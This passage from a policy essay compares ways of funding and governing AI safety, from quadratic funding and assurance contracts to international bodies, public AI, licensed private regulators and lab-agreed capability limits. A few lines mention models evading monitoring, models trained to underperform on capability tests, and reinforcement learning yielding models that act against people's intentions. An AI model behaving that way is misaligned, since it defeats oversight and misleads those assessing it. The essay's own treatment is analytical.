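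Gitcoin, which uses quadratic funding, had distributed over $50 million by June 2023, and Plurality's *Social Markets*, a chapter in a book that Weyl co-wrote, puts the total for platforms of this kind at more than $100 million. Most of the money has gone to open-source software, whose users can often tell whether a program helps them. But few people can tell whether a method for controlling AI works, so a popular video about AI risk might attract more funding than an important but obscure proof. Quadratic funding seems better suited to AI projects where the public knows what it needs, such as tests that communities write to see how models treat them.

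The sponsor still has to find the matching money. The Plurality chapter suggests taxing the wealth that shared goods create. For example, a better local school raises the value of nearby land, and in theory a land tax could recover enough to pay for every school improvement worth making. The equivalent for AI safety might be a tax on the labs or chip makers whose business depends on avoiding a disaster, though only a state could impose it.

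### Which goods deserve the money?

Buterin has since come to doubt the phrase "public goods funding". In *We should talk less about public goods funding*, Buterin (2025) complains that people use "public good" for whatever a government provides, or for almost any project they want to praise. A Twitter search for people "building a public good" quickly turned up commercial projects with their own cryptocurrency tokens. He also notes a widespread belief that funders reward what sounds good and favour insiders who present themselves well.

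Buterin would rather fund "open source" work, meaning work that anyone can inspect, use and change. The term has had an agreed definition for decades, so a funder can check whether a project meets it. Open source projects aren't always valuable, so funders would still have to choose the best ones.

This rule is too narrow for AI safety. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon protects everyone, but publishing the questions and correct answers could help someone make the weapon. A secret test of a monitor also becomes less useful once developers can train on it. Buterin argues that if people would be uncomfortable publishing a defence project, it probably doesn't benefit the world as a whole. That may be true of most new weapons, but not of dangerous-capability tests. The rule could also favour releasing a powerful model that anyone could strip of its safeguards.

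Siddarth and colleagues want to replace the category of public goods with a broader one, "supermodular" goods, which are easier to provide to many people at once than to one person at a time. Many of these goods are "anti-rival", meaning that one person's use makes them more valuable to others. A messaging app, for example, becomes more useful to a person as more of their friends join. The category includes goods whose owners can exclude people, so it covers many systems that economists would not call public goods.

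A shared system for reporting AI incidents would have both properties. Suppose it costs $100 million to build and run, and when one lab reports its accidents, each of the other labs gains $7.5 million.

| Labs taking part | Gain for each lab | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| 3 | $15 million | $45 million |
| 4 | $22.5 million | $90 million |
| 5 | $30 million | $150 million |

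The system is worth its cost only if all five labs take part. As in the earlier example of a discovery split between two teams, paying each lab the $60 million in value it adds by joining would cost twice what the system is worth. High entry fees would keep labs out, making the system less useful to the ones that pay.

Siddarth and colleagues conclude that supermodular goods need a mixture of market, democratic and community funding, and give quadratic funding as an example. They would let companies as well as nonprofits receive matching money, perhaps in return for giving the community some say in how they operate. Their theory helps explain why companies underfund shared systems and why one owner often comes to dominate them. But AI models can be supermodular too, so a funder can't use the category to identify which projects make AI safer.

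### Paying people to pledge

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract in 1998 for goods that need many contributors. In an ordinary assurance contract, such as a Kickstarter campaign, people pay only if pledges reach a target. This protects them from paying for a project that fails, but someone who expects it to fail has no reason to pledge, so if everyone expects failure, nobody pledges. Tabarrok's contract pays a bonus to those who pledged if the target is missed.

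For the incident-reporting system, an organiser could ask each of the five labs to pledge $22 million. If all five agree, the organiser collects $110 million, builds the system for $100 million and keeps the rest as a fee. If any lab refuses, the others pay nothing and receive $1 million each. One lab's choice then looks like this:

| | All four other labs pledge | At least one other lab refuses |
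|---|---|---|
| This lab pledges | Gains $8 million | Gains $1 million |
| This lab refuses | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

Pledging is better in both cases, so the lab doesn't have to guess what the others will do. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Because every lab faces the same payoffs, all five should pledge, and the organiser should never have to pay the bonus.

This could be a cheap use of philanthropic money. The most the organiser could owe is $4 million, if four labs pledged and one refused. A donor who guaranteed that sum could help get the labs to spend $110 million. The economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found in laboratory experiments that refund bonuses made groups more likely to reach their targets. The contract has had little use outside such experiments.

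Pledging is the dominant strategy only because the project requires every lab's pledge. Suppose instead that the money paid for a published safety method worth $30 million to each lab, and that four pledges of $27 million were enough. A lab that expected the other four to pledge would gain $3 million by pledging too and $30 million by staying out. Requiring all five pledges would remove the temptation to free ride, but it would also let any one lab block the project.

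A veto matters if the labs value the project differently. One lab might expect reports of its accidents to cost it $10 million in lost business. If joining would leave it $2 million worse off overall, it would refuse, and the organiser would owe the other four labs $1 million each. The organiser could offer that lab a discount, but then every lab would have a reason to exaggerate its expected losses.

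The labs would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Payments are much easier to verify than honest reporting. A lab could pay its $22 million, report only minor accidents and learn from everyone else's serious ones, and the other four might never be able to prove it.

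## Who would direct AI development

Directing AI development is harder than paying for shared research or reporting systems, because someone may have to tell a lab to delay a model it has already spent billions of dollars on. People have proposed joint international projects, worldwide share ownership, public AI services, licensed private regulators and agreements among the labs. These proposals differ in who would decide, who would pay and, most of all, what would happen to a developer that refused to cooperate.

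### A CERN or an Intelsat for AI

Many countries could direct AI development together through a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory that member governments would fund and send delegates to oversee, as they do at the physics laboratory near Geneva. Some people use the phrase for a laboratory that would build the most advanced AI, and others for one that would only do safety research.

Bostrom thinks an international laboratory for building AI would be fairer than a project run by one country, and perhaps more acceptable to other great powers. But it would need enormous public funding, and he doubts that governments could set it up quickly or that it could keep pace with companies. Physicists at CERN can share their results with anyone, but an AI laboratory would have to stop its staff from stealing a model before anyone had made it safe. This would be difficult because the staff would come from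 many countries and might have diplomatic protection.

Intelsat offers a more commercial model. It was a consortium of governments, based in Washington, that built a worldwide satellite communications network. Member countries were shareholders and earned a return on their investment. Their votes depended on how much they had invested and how much they used the network, but in a second chamber each country had one vote, and some decisions needed a large majority. The United States dominated Intelsat at first and gradually shared power. An "Intelsat for AI" might therefore appeal to an American government more than a CERN for AI would, since the United States could begin with most of the votes and expect a profit.

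Neither model gives its members any power over developers outside the project. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival to Intelsat called Intersputnik, and several other countries launched their own satellites. A joint AI project would have rivals too, unless every capable country agreed to ban them. Bostrom currently sees little political will for that. If governments did agree, the ban would have more influence over AI development than the joint laboratory, which would mainly give countries a reason to accept the ban.

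Both models fail two of the four tests of separateness, money and appointment, because governments would fund them and choose their leaders. Both could pass the purpose test if a treaty fixed their aims. They would pass the enforcement test only because they would run their own laboratories and would not control anyone else's. No international organisation is publicly known to be building frontier AI.

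### Four kinds of international body

Countries could also cooperate without building AI themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible tasks among four types of institution. Its writers included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Institution | What it would do | Existing models | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
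| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | The UN's aviation agency; the International Atomic Energy Agency | Slow standard-setting; persuading countries to join |
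| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries | Spreading dangerous technology; countries may lack the skills and infrastructure to benefit |
| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research on a very large scale | CERN; the ITER fusion project | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from labs |

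Only the Governance Organization would have much power over an unwilling developer, and it would get that power from its member states. Countries already bar flights from places whose aviation safety has not been certified, and Ho and colleagues suggest they could restrict AI imports in the same way. Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could also sell them only to those that accept the rules. Compliance checks could range from self-reporting by countries to inspections of large data centres. Training an advanced model takes so much computing power that a big project would be hard to hide. Even so, states may fear that inspectors will steal secrets, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons.

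The organisation would probably not be separate from governments in its funding or appointments, since its members would most likely be governments. It would not be separate in enforcement either, because it would rely on their trade and border controls. Ho and colleagues leave open whether companies and civil society groups would also help run it.

The Collaborative might be able to influence countries by offering its AI only to those that agreed to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. This would work only if the AI was good enough for countries to want it, and AI that good could also be dangerous if misused. Ho and colleagues think the Collaborative might have to exclude countries likely to misuse it.

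#### The AI Safety Project

The AI Safety Project is the type that comes closest to a new independent institution. It would have its own engineers and large amounts of computing power, and would recruit leading researchers to work on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. Labs would let it study their models under negotiated agreements. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI labs and civil society groups to lead the work at first, with more countries joining later. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but it could keep commercially valuable inventions for its members, or license them cheaply, to give countries a reason to join.

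A joint project would let labs and countries pool money for research that each underfunds alone. A large, prestigious laboratory might also attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else.

Ho and colleagues had two main concerns about their idea. The first was that the project would take safety researchers away from the labs, where they can see how developers build models and object when something looks wrong. If 20 of a lab's 50 safety researchers left for the project, the world would still have the same number of researchers, but the lab would be more likely to miss a fault in its next model. Researchers could hold posts at both places, but those still paid by a lab would be less independent of it.

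The second concern was access to models. A researcher who can examine a model closely may be able to copy it, train an imitation on its answers or work out how the lab made it. Labs would therefore be reluctant to give outsiders access, and a leak could spread dangerous technology. The project could reduce the risk by limiting its membership and giving each researcher only the access their work needs. Researchers can often test a model's behaviour by sending it questions over the internet. They need the model itself to study its internal workings, but an older, less sensitive one may be good enough.

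These remedies make the project more practical, but a lab could still refuse to take part, as it can with METR. Even if the project published a better way to control AI, it could not make a careless lab use that method. The project is therefore mainly a way to fund research, although it appears among proposals for governing AI. How many of the four tests it passes depends on who sets it up. It could pass all four if it had donors' money, an independent board and a charitable purpose.

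Governments have since tried parts of all four ideas. A group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published its first full international report on AI safety in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI that August. Together they do much of the work proposed for the Commission. National AI safety institutes formed a network in 2024 to work on shared testing methods, but it cannot inspect anyone. Current AI, a partnership of governments, charities and companies that supports AI in the public interest, began in 2025 with $400 million in commitments and resembles a smaller version of the Collaborative. The closest thing to the Safety Project may be the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute and international partners launched in 2025 with £15 million. IFP estimates that the American testing centre would need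 about four times that amount each year.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom would leave AI development to companies whose shares people and governments almost anywhere could buy. The host government, most likely the American one, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them or subject them to special taxes. In one version, the government favours a single company and holds back its competitors. In another, several companies compete, much as they do now. Bostrom does not choose between these versions. A single company could pause to work on safety without being overtaken, whereas if a company with competitors refused to sell a harmful product, a rival might sell it instead.

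His case against a nationalised project is partly about secrecy. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Truman didn't find out until after President Roosevelt died. A secret AI project could give a few officials extraordinary power. If a company builds the AI under government rules, the company and the government can restrain each other. Foreign investors would also share in the profits. In the race model, this makes losing less harmful to their countries, so their governments might feel less need to race.

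The argument for a shareholder-owned company over an international project is mainly practical. Company law already exists, investors already supply the money, and the labs would be more willing to accept it. A treaty could take years to negotiate, and Bostrom thinks powerful AI may arrive before then. He also thinks shareholders would defend the company against seizure. Multinational companies sometimes seek the same protection by bringing in prominent local families as investors when they build in countries with weak courts.

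Bostrom recognises that the United States could refuse to sell its rivals the best models even if they owned shares, so they might still build their own AI. He claims only that share ownership would reduce the pressure to compete. He intends this ownership model for the period before AI far exceeds human abilities, and expects people to need a different system after that.

#### Unequal wealth

One objection is that rich people would own most of the shares, since the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom replies by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a group shares everything equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of the population. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, so a project that belonged equally to all of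 them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

Under the same formula, his proposal compares less favorably with an international project. If countries with half the world's people owned a project and shared it equally among their citizens, the coefficient would be 0.5. Bostrom accepts that people can imagine fairer arrangements than his, but doubts that powerful countries would agree to them. The figures therefore support his model over an American national project, but his case against a joint project depends on how likely governments are to create one.

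Governments, charities and public wealth funds could buy shares for people who can't afford their own. Taxes on profits would also spread some of the gains. Neither would help much in a country whose government could not afford shares and had no AI company to tax.

#### Weak public control

Owning shares may also give people little say over what the company does. Bostrom suggests several classes of stock with, for illustration, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Suppose the public owns a billion shares with one vote each, and the founders and their allies own 10 million shares with 1,000 votes each. The public would receive about 99% of the profits but have only 9% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread the votes widely too, but founders have reasons to keep them. Anthropic's flotation brought his model closer by letting the public buy shares in a frontier lab, but the founders' special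 share limits what those investors can decide.

Most public control would therefore have to come from the host government, which could block a dangerous product or halt development. Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very fast. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which commanders can't run by issuing regulations. He suggests officials might instead meet the company regularly, work inside it or join an oversight board.

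The protections for investors could weaken this control. Bostrom wants politicians and business leaders to own shares so that they will oppose any attempt to seize the company. These shareholders would also have a reason to oppose a safety rule that cut the company's value. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI companies' monopoly profits as work disappears, but a promise not to impose special taxes could stop a government from doing so.

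Bostrom also mentions a technical way to protect foreign investors. For example, nine countries could each hold a secret key, and American data centres would keep running only while at least four of the countries sent regular signals. Six countries acting together could then shut the data centres down if the United States tried to take over the company, or for other reasons, such as fear of what the company was about to build. This would give foreign governments real power over a developer, but the United States would have to let them switch off computers on its soil.

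Open Global Investment depends on markets for its funding and leadership, since investors provide the money and shareholders choose most directors. Its purpose would be separate from markets only if the company were a public benefit corporation. It depends on government for enforcement, because the host government would have to restrain any company that ignored the public interest.

### Public AI

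Instead of trying to control private companies, a public body could offer an alternative to them. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that favours this approach, argues that regulation gives societies a way to slow AI down but no way to choose where it goes. It defines public AI by three features:

- People can use it free or at cost.
- The public has ultimate control over its development.
- It has lasting funding and rules that stop anyone from taking it into private ownership.

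Its white paper describes several levels of ambition. Governments could provide shared resources, such as computing power for universities and small companies, or training data. They could build whole services to compete with ChatGPT or Claude. Or they could pay for tools that companies neglect, such as a free medical adviser for people who can't see a doctor. The 2024 paper cites public models in Sweden and Singapore and public computing schemes in the United States and Canada, but no public service that covered everything from computing power to the finished product.

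The paper's main precedent is the BBC, whose charter gives it a public mission and some independence from ministers. A public AI corporation could have a similar charter and ask citizens' assemblies to help set its priorities. For example, it might spend more on languages with few speakers, or decline to build tools that mainly replace workers. The public would have more direct influence over such a body than over a private lab, provided its managers had to act on the assemblies' recommendations.

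Taxpayers would probably provide most of the money. The Public AI Network also considers donations, partnerships with companies and fees that cover running costs. A public developer that releases a model for anyone to download still has to find money for the next one, while companies can charge customers to run the released model. Public computing power would let the developer run it too.

Plurality's *Policy*, a chapter from the book Weyl co-wrote, describes a future in which governments and charities spend about 1% of GDP, or nearly $1 trillion a year worldwide, on public digital research and infrastructure. That is ten times Ransohoff's upper estimate for all giving from AI fortunes, so governments would have to pay for most of it. International networks of volunteers, universities and other groups would do much of the building, with support from digital ministries.

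The chapter's main historical example is the research agency that paid for the beginnings of the internet. In the 1960s, its programme manager J. C. R. Licklider chose a goal, a network that would let people work together through computers, and funded several universities to compete and cooperate on the parts without deciding in advance which designs would win. Plurality attributes the later dominance of a few technology companies to the government's failure to keep investing. A newer example is Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, where the public helps choose the 20 best teams and five winners get the president's commitment to support their projects. Voters use quadratic voting, in which one vote for a team takes one credit, two votes take four and three take nine. This lets people show how strongly they support a team, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last.

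These examples show that public money can produce useful technology without a government designing every part. They are weaker evidence that it can steer the most capable AI, because Licklider did not have to stop anyone else from building a dangerous network. A public AI service could take customers from a reckless lab or set a safety standard that others copied, but it could not stop the lab. It would also need to be good enough for people to choose it. Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer and released in September 2025, was well behind the best private models. If a government spent enough to catch up, it would add another team to the race, so public AI may be safest when it does not try to lead.

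A public AI agency would depend on the government for its money and for the appointment of its leaders. A charter like the BBC's would make its purpose independent of the government and its appointments somewhat more independent. The agency would not need the government to enforce its role, because nobody would have to use it.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a way to regulate developers that relies less on officials' technical knowledge. They call it a regulatory market, and it would work like this:

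1. The government decides what results it wants. For example, an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits.
3. Every developer must sign up with one of them and pay its fees. The government penalises any developer that does not.
4. The private regulators work out which tests and precautions will achieve the required results, and check that their customers follow them.
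5. The government checks the regulators, and suspends or cancels the licence of any that fall short.

Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable, and the private regulators would work out the technical details. Because these regulators would compete for customers, they would have a reason to invest in better and cheaper tests, perhaps using AI to check AI. They could also pay higher salaries than a government department.

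A private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), already regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules and can fine or expel its members, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and supervises FINRA. But FINRA has no competitors, and some critics think it now behaves much like a government body. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete because they think that the hard part of regulating AI is inventing ways to test and control it, and that a monopoly would have less reason to do this well.

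#### The race to leniency

Competition could also make the regulators too lenient. Suppose two of them each have five developers as customers, and each developer brings in $4 million of profit a year. If one regulator relaxes its tests, it could attract the other's five customers and earn an extra $20 million a year. If the government finds out, the regulator loses its licence and future profits worth, say, $200 million. Relaxing the tests for a year pays if the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

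Something like this happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage bonds they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. The American government had officially recognised the main agencies, but that did not keep them strict.

Hadfield argues that private regulators would have a reason to resist capture by the companies they regulate, because a regulator would lose all its business if the government cancelled its licence. There would be fewer regulators than developers for the government to monitor, and it could demand whatever data it needed. Competing regulators would also have a reason to report one another. Hadfield claims only that private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones.

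This answer is more convincing for some risks than for others. If a private regulator is too lenient with self-driving cars, the government can see the accident rate rise within months. But a test of whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons could be useless for years before an attack revealed the problem, so the government would have to examine the test itself. It would then need much of the expertise that the private regulators were supposed to supply.

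The threat to cancel a regulator's licence also has to be believable. If nearly all the frontier labs were customers of one regulator, cancelling its licence could halt the industry until another took over, so officials might hesitate. Hadfield wants rules that make it easy for developers to switch regulators, and accepts that each field must be large enough to support several. Frontier AI may be too small for that, because it has only a few large developers.

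California lawmakers have considered a weaker version. SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025 but not passed that year, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Under the original terms, certification was voluntary. A developer that obtained it would have gained a defence against some lawsuits if its model hurt someone, while one that declined would have kept its ordinary legal liability. The defence would also have given developers more reason to choose a lenient certifier.

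Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a regulator would usually fail the money test because the developers it regulated would pay it. A nonprofit regulator could pass the appointment test, but a for-profit one would fail because its owners would control it. Both would pass the purpose test as long as a licence bound them to the government's goals. Both would fail the enforcement test, since only the law would oblige developers to obey them.

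### Limits agreed among labs

Labs could also agree to restrain themselves. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) can exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want limits even for AI that shares human goals, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand.

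In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". The criticism is fair if each lab decides for itself when to change a limit, but it would be less fair if labs had to satisfy outside experts first.

The labs would also need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well it has learned to do so:

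perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual next word in its first prediction, and n is the number of words. (Real models use pieces of words.) Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 1/4 the first time and 1/16 the second. The product is 1/64, its square root is 1/8, and the perplexity is 8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid labs from going below a certain perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

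Perplexity has the advantage of giving labs a common number that they can measure before they finish training a model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a commenter who preferred it to a limit on computing power. Labs keep finding ways to get more from the same computers, and perplexity would reflect those gains. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, even though they help competitors judge the company's progress.

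In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that pretraining loss is useful for research but listed three problems with using it as a limit.

First, a limit on loss misses what a model learns in the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems and completing tasks. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores them at 127 and 142.5 on its internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3.

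The second problem is that a lab could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

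Kaplan would also track how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder to standardise, and labs could train models to do badly on them. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, so he may have an interest in which measure the industry adopts. However, anyone with the models' loss figures and test results can check his first objection.

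Perplexity also doesn't measure how far AI is ahead of people. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, even ones that were far worse at most jobs. Someone would still have to decide what level of perplexity indicates an unacceptable lead over human ability.

Even a perfect measure would not make a lab obey the common limits. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each lab would adopt the limits and make its own commitment to them. Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause partly because rivals might carry on. An agreement that covered every frontier lab would remove that reason, but it would return if one lab refused to join. The others could criticise that lab or stop working with it, but they could not fine it or close its data centres, and competition law might prevent them from punishing it together.

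Under a voluntary agreement to wait, the labs would bear any losses from the delay and pay for their own safeguards. As a group, they are not independent of markets in their funding or in who appoints their leaders, since they depend on investors and customers for money and most answer to their owners. They are not independent in purpose either, because Google's parent is an ordinary company. The agreement would meet the test of independent enforcement only because it gives no one the power to compel the labs.

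### What happens when a developer refuses

| Proposal | Who decides | If a developer refuses | Who pays | Tests it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN or Intelsat for AI | Member governments | Nothing, unless governments ban rival projects | Member governments | Purpose, enforcement |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Mainly member governments | Countries can restrict its chips or its exports | Probably member governments | Purpose |
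| AI Safety Project | Governments, labs or an independent board | Researchers work without its models | Governments, labs or donors | Up to all four |
| Open Global Investment | Directors, shareholders and the host government | The host government can block its products | Investors | Purpose, if a public benefit corporation |
| Public AI | A public body, with help from citizens | Nothing, though customers can leave | Mainly taxpayers | Purpose, enforcement |
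| Regulatory market | The government sets goals; private regulators set the details | The government penalises it | Developers | Purpose; appointment too for nonprofits |
| Limits agreed among labs | The labs | Other labs can criticise it | The labs | Enforcement |

Every proposal that could force a developer to stop relies on a government for that power, so it fails the enforcement test. The AI Safety Project is the only proposal that could pass all four tests, but it would do research and could not force a developer to stop.

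Independent bodies could still help direct AI development. A nonprofit could be licensed as a regulator, or check whether labs were keeping to limits they had agreed to. Its findings would matter more if it had a legal right to examine models and a government was ready to act on what it found.

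## The case for adapting the institutions we have

If every scheme that could stop a reckless lab relies on a government, people might do better to improve governments than to build around them. Goldstein and Salib would also keep markets, arguing in *Liberalism Forever* that democratically governed markets, which they call liberalism, are the best way to manage even the far future, including one with transformative AI and space settlements. In a Forethought interview, they treat this as a null hypothesis, a view to keep unless there is good evidence against it.

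### What Marx did not foresee

Karl Marx was right that wages in the early industrial economy were under pressure and that owners were accumulating capital and power. He projected these trends forward, predicted a crisis and wanted to replace capitalism. But industrial countries used the wealth from growth to build welfare states, and the economy created jobs that a nineteenth-century coal miner could not have imagined, such as ultrasound technician. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. Goldstein and Salib think many people who worry about AI make the same mistake as Marx, because they project the dangers forward and leave out how society will respond.

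They say much the same about monopoly. John D. Rockefeller had an enormous early lead in oil, but others could invent better uses for oil or substitutes for it, and the US government eventually broke up his company, Standard Oil.

But these responses were slow. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and the Supreme Court did not order its break-up until 1911. When Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, no woman could vote for the British Parliament, and women did not get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928. A ten-year transition would be over before responses this slow arrived.

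People who wanted radical change also helped bring about the response. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced health insurance for workers in 1883 partly to weaken the socialists. British workers insured one another against sickness through mutual clubs called friendly societies long before Parliament made insurance compulsory in 1911. Parliament used these societies to run much of its scheme. Liberal countries adapted partly by absorbing institutions that others had built, so the Marx example gives some support to both sides.

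*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is far more pessimistic about democracy. It draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought the American Constitution protected property so well that voters were powerless against owners. By this reasoning, a democracy that fails to restrain rich companies is working as designed, and it is "simply delusional" to expect it to control AI. This view goes too far, because taxes and benefits reduce inequality in every rich democracy. If the objection were right, it would also count against foundations funded by shares in AI labs, because their money comes from the same owners.

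### Undoing mistakes

Goldstein and Salib's argument that democracies can correct their errors applies well to an unpredictable period. Voters can dismiss a bad government without violence, and the losers accept the result because they expect another chance to win. Democracies can also change their own institutions, for example by amending a constitution or adopting a new voting system. Goldstein and Salib think these abilities will matter more in the future, because nobody will know in advance which policies work, and a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad one in place for just as long.

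They compare liberalism with rule by a few well-meaning people. In their example, which uses invented numbers, such a group could seize power and would have a 20% chance of creating a future worth half as much as the best possible one. If failure is worth nothing, the plan is worth 10% of the best future on average. Liberalism would be far better if markets and democracy were certain to achieve 45%, and it would still come out ahead if their chance of doing so were above about 22%.

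Few supporters of independent institutions want to seize power, so the example is mainly an argument against bodies that could overrule elected governments. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a "long reflection", a long period in which humanity could work out its values before making irreversible choices. This might need such a body. With growth of 3% a year, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. To hold the world still for that long, someone would have to stop ordinary growth, and anyone able to do that would be dangerously powerful.

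Future people cannot take part in elections or markets, as Barrett and Schmidt note in *Longtermist political philosophy*. A foundation could try to represent them, but they could not complain if it did so badly. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt argues that concern for the far future is a reason to be a liberal, particularly for people unsure about the facts and about morality. Schmidt accepts that protecting later generations may justify some limits on freedom now.

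### How much would have to change?

Goldstein and Salib say that liberal institutions will need updating, perhaps "radically". Their main example is voting. A company could make millions of copies of an AI with whatever opinions the company chose, whereas parents cannot dictate their children's politics. If every AI had a vote and each cost $1,000 to create, matching 150 million human voters would cost $150 billion, less than the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth in May 2026.

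They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that simply act for a particular person. For AI systems with goals of their own, a country could cap their combined share of the vote, limit how fast they reproduce, or require new ones to have randomly varied political views. Many of these rules would have to go into the constitution, where an ordinary majority could not repeal them. Goldstein and Salib would also give such systems legal rights and duties, so that they had something to lose by breaking the law. Courts would then need a way to tell one AI from another.

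Many people would describe these as new institutions. Goldstein and Salib want to preserve the mechanism in which people respond to prices and voters can remove their leaders. METR fits within it, since any free society lets people form an association and publish what they find. A private council that could halt AI development would not fit if voters could not dismiss it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who should have the final say, and less about whether to build new institutions.

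Goldstein and Salib also focus mainly on the far future. Even if markets and democracy would govern a transformed world best, today's versions might not get people to that world. In the interview, they discuss how loyal AI officials and soldiers could help autocracies compete.

A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who fear permanent inequality could concentrate in the meantime on keeping government democratic, because voters who lived alongside immortal, unemployed plutocrats would probably tax them. One step would be for the White House to ask AI labs to train their models to obey the government when it and the company disagree. That would make a coup by a company harder, but it would also make the models more likely to obey a president who wanted to cancel elections.

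### Preparing governments to decide later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) focus more on the next ten years. They think transformative AI could arrive in that time, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure ways to share information. They would therefore hold off on strict rules for now and spend heavily on governments' ability to make good rules quickly.

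California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have become outdated quickly because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new law to cover that model, whereas an agency with the power to define a "frontier model" could have changed the definition itself.

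Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals give officials information, people or time:

| Measure | What the government gains | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports from frontier labs | Test results and details of security | Small: a rule proposed under President Biden meant about five companies sending an email every few months |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Warnings of serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law | Some frivolous lawsuits and leaked trade secrets |
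| More testing by government and outside groups | Evidence about models, and practice in handling it | Money and scarce experts |
| Security standards for labs | Time to act before a rival steals a dangerous model | Work for the labs, though the standards would be voluntary |
| A reserve of private-sector experts | Skilled people in an emergency | Many would come from the companies they had to judge |

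The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost any amount on such measures. A $1 billion programme with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worth funding if success were worth more than $20 billion, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of American GDP. But the same calculation would also justify many independent institutions, so it supports spending more without showing who should do the spending.

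Winter and Bullock also worry that governments will misuse what they build. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to punish an American company over a contract by using powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies. They therefore propose no broad new emergency powers and suggest letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

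States can also keep options open. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish their safety policies. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock would prefer one federal system but thought it foolish to abolish the second-best option before creating a better one.

### Von Neumann's small decisions

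Watney wants many capable institutions, some in government and some outside it. He takes this step-by-step outlook from *Can we survive technology?*, an essay that the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) wrote for *Fortune* magazine, mainly about nuclear weapons and control of the climate. Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had been survivable partly because it had room to spread across more territory and into larger political units, but that by 1955 there was no more room because new technologies affected the whole earth.

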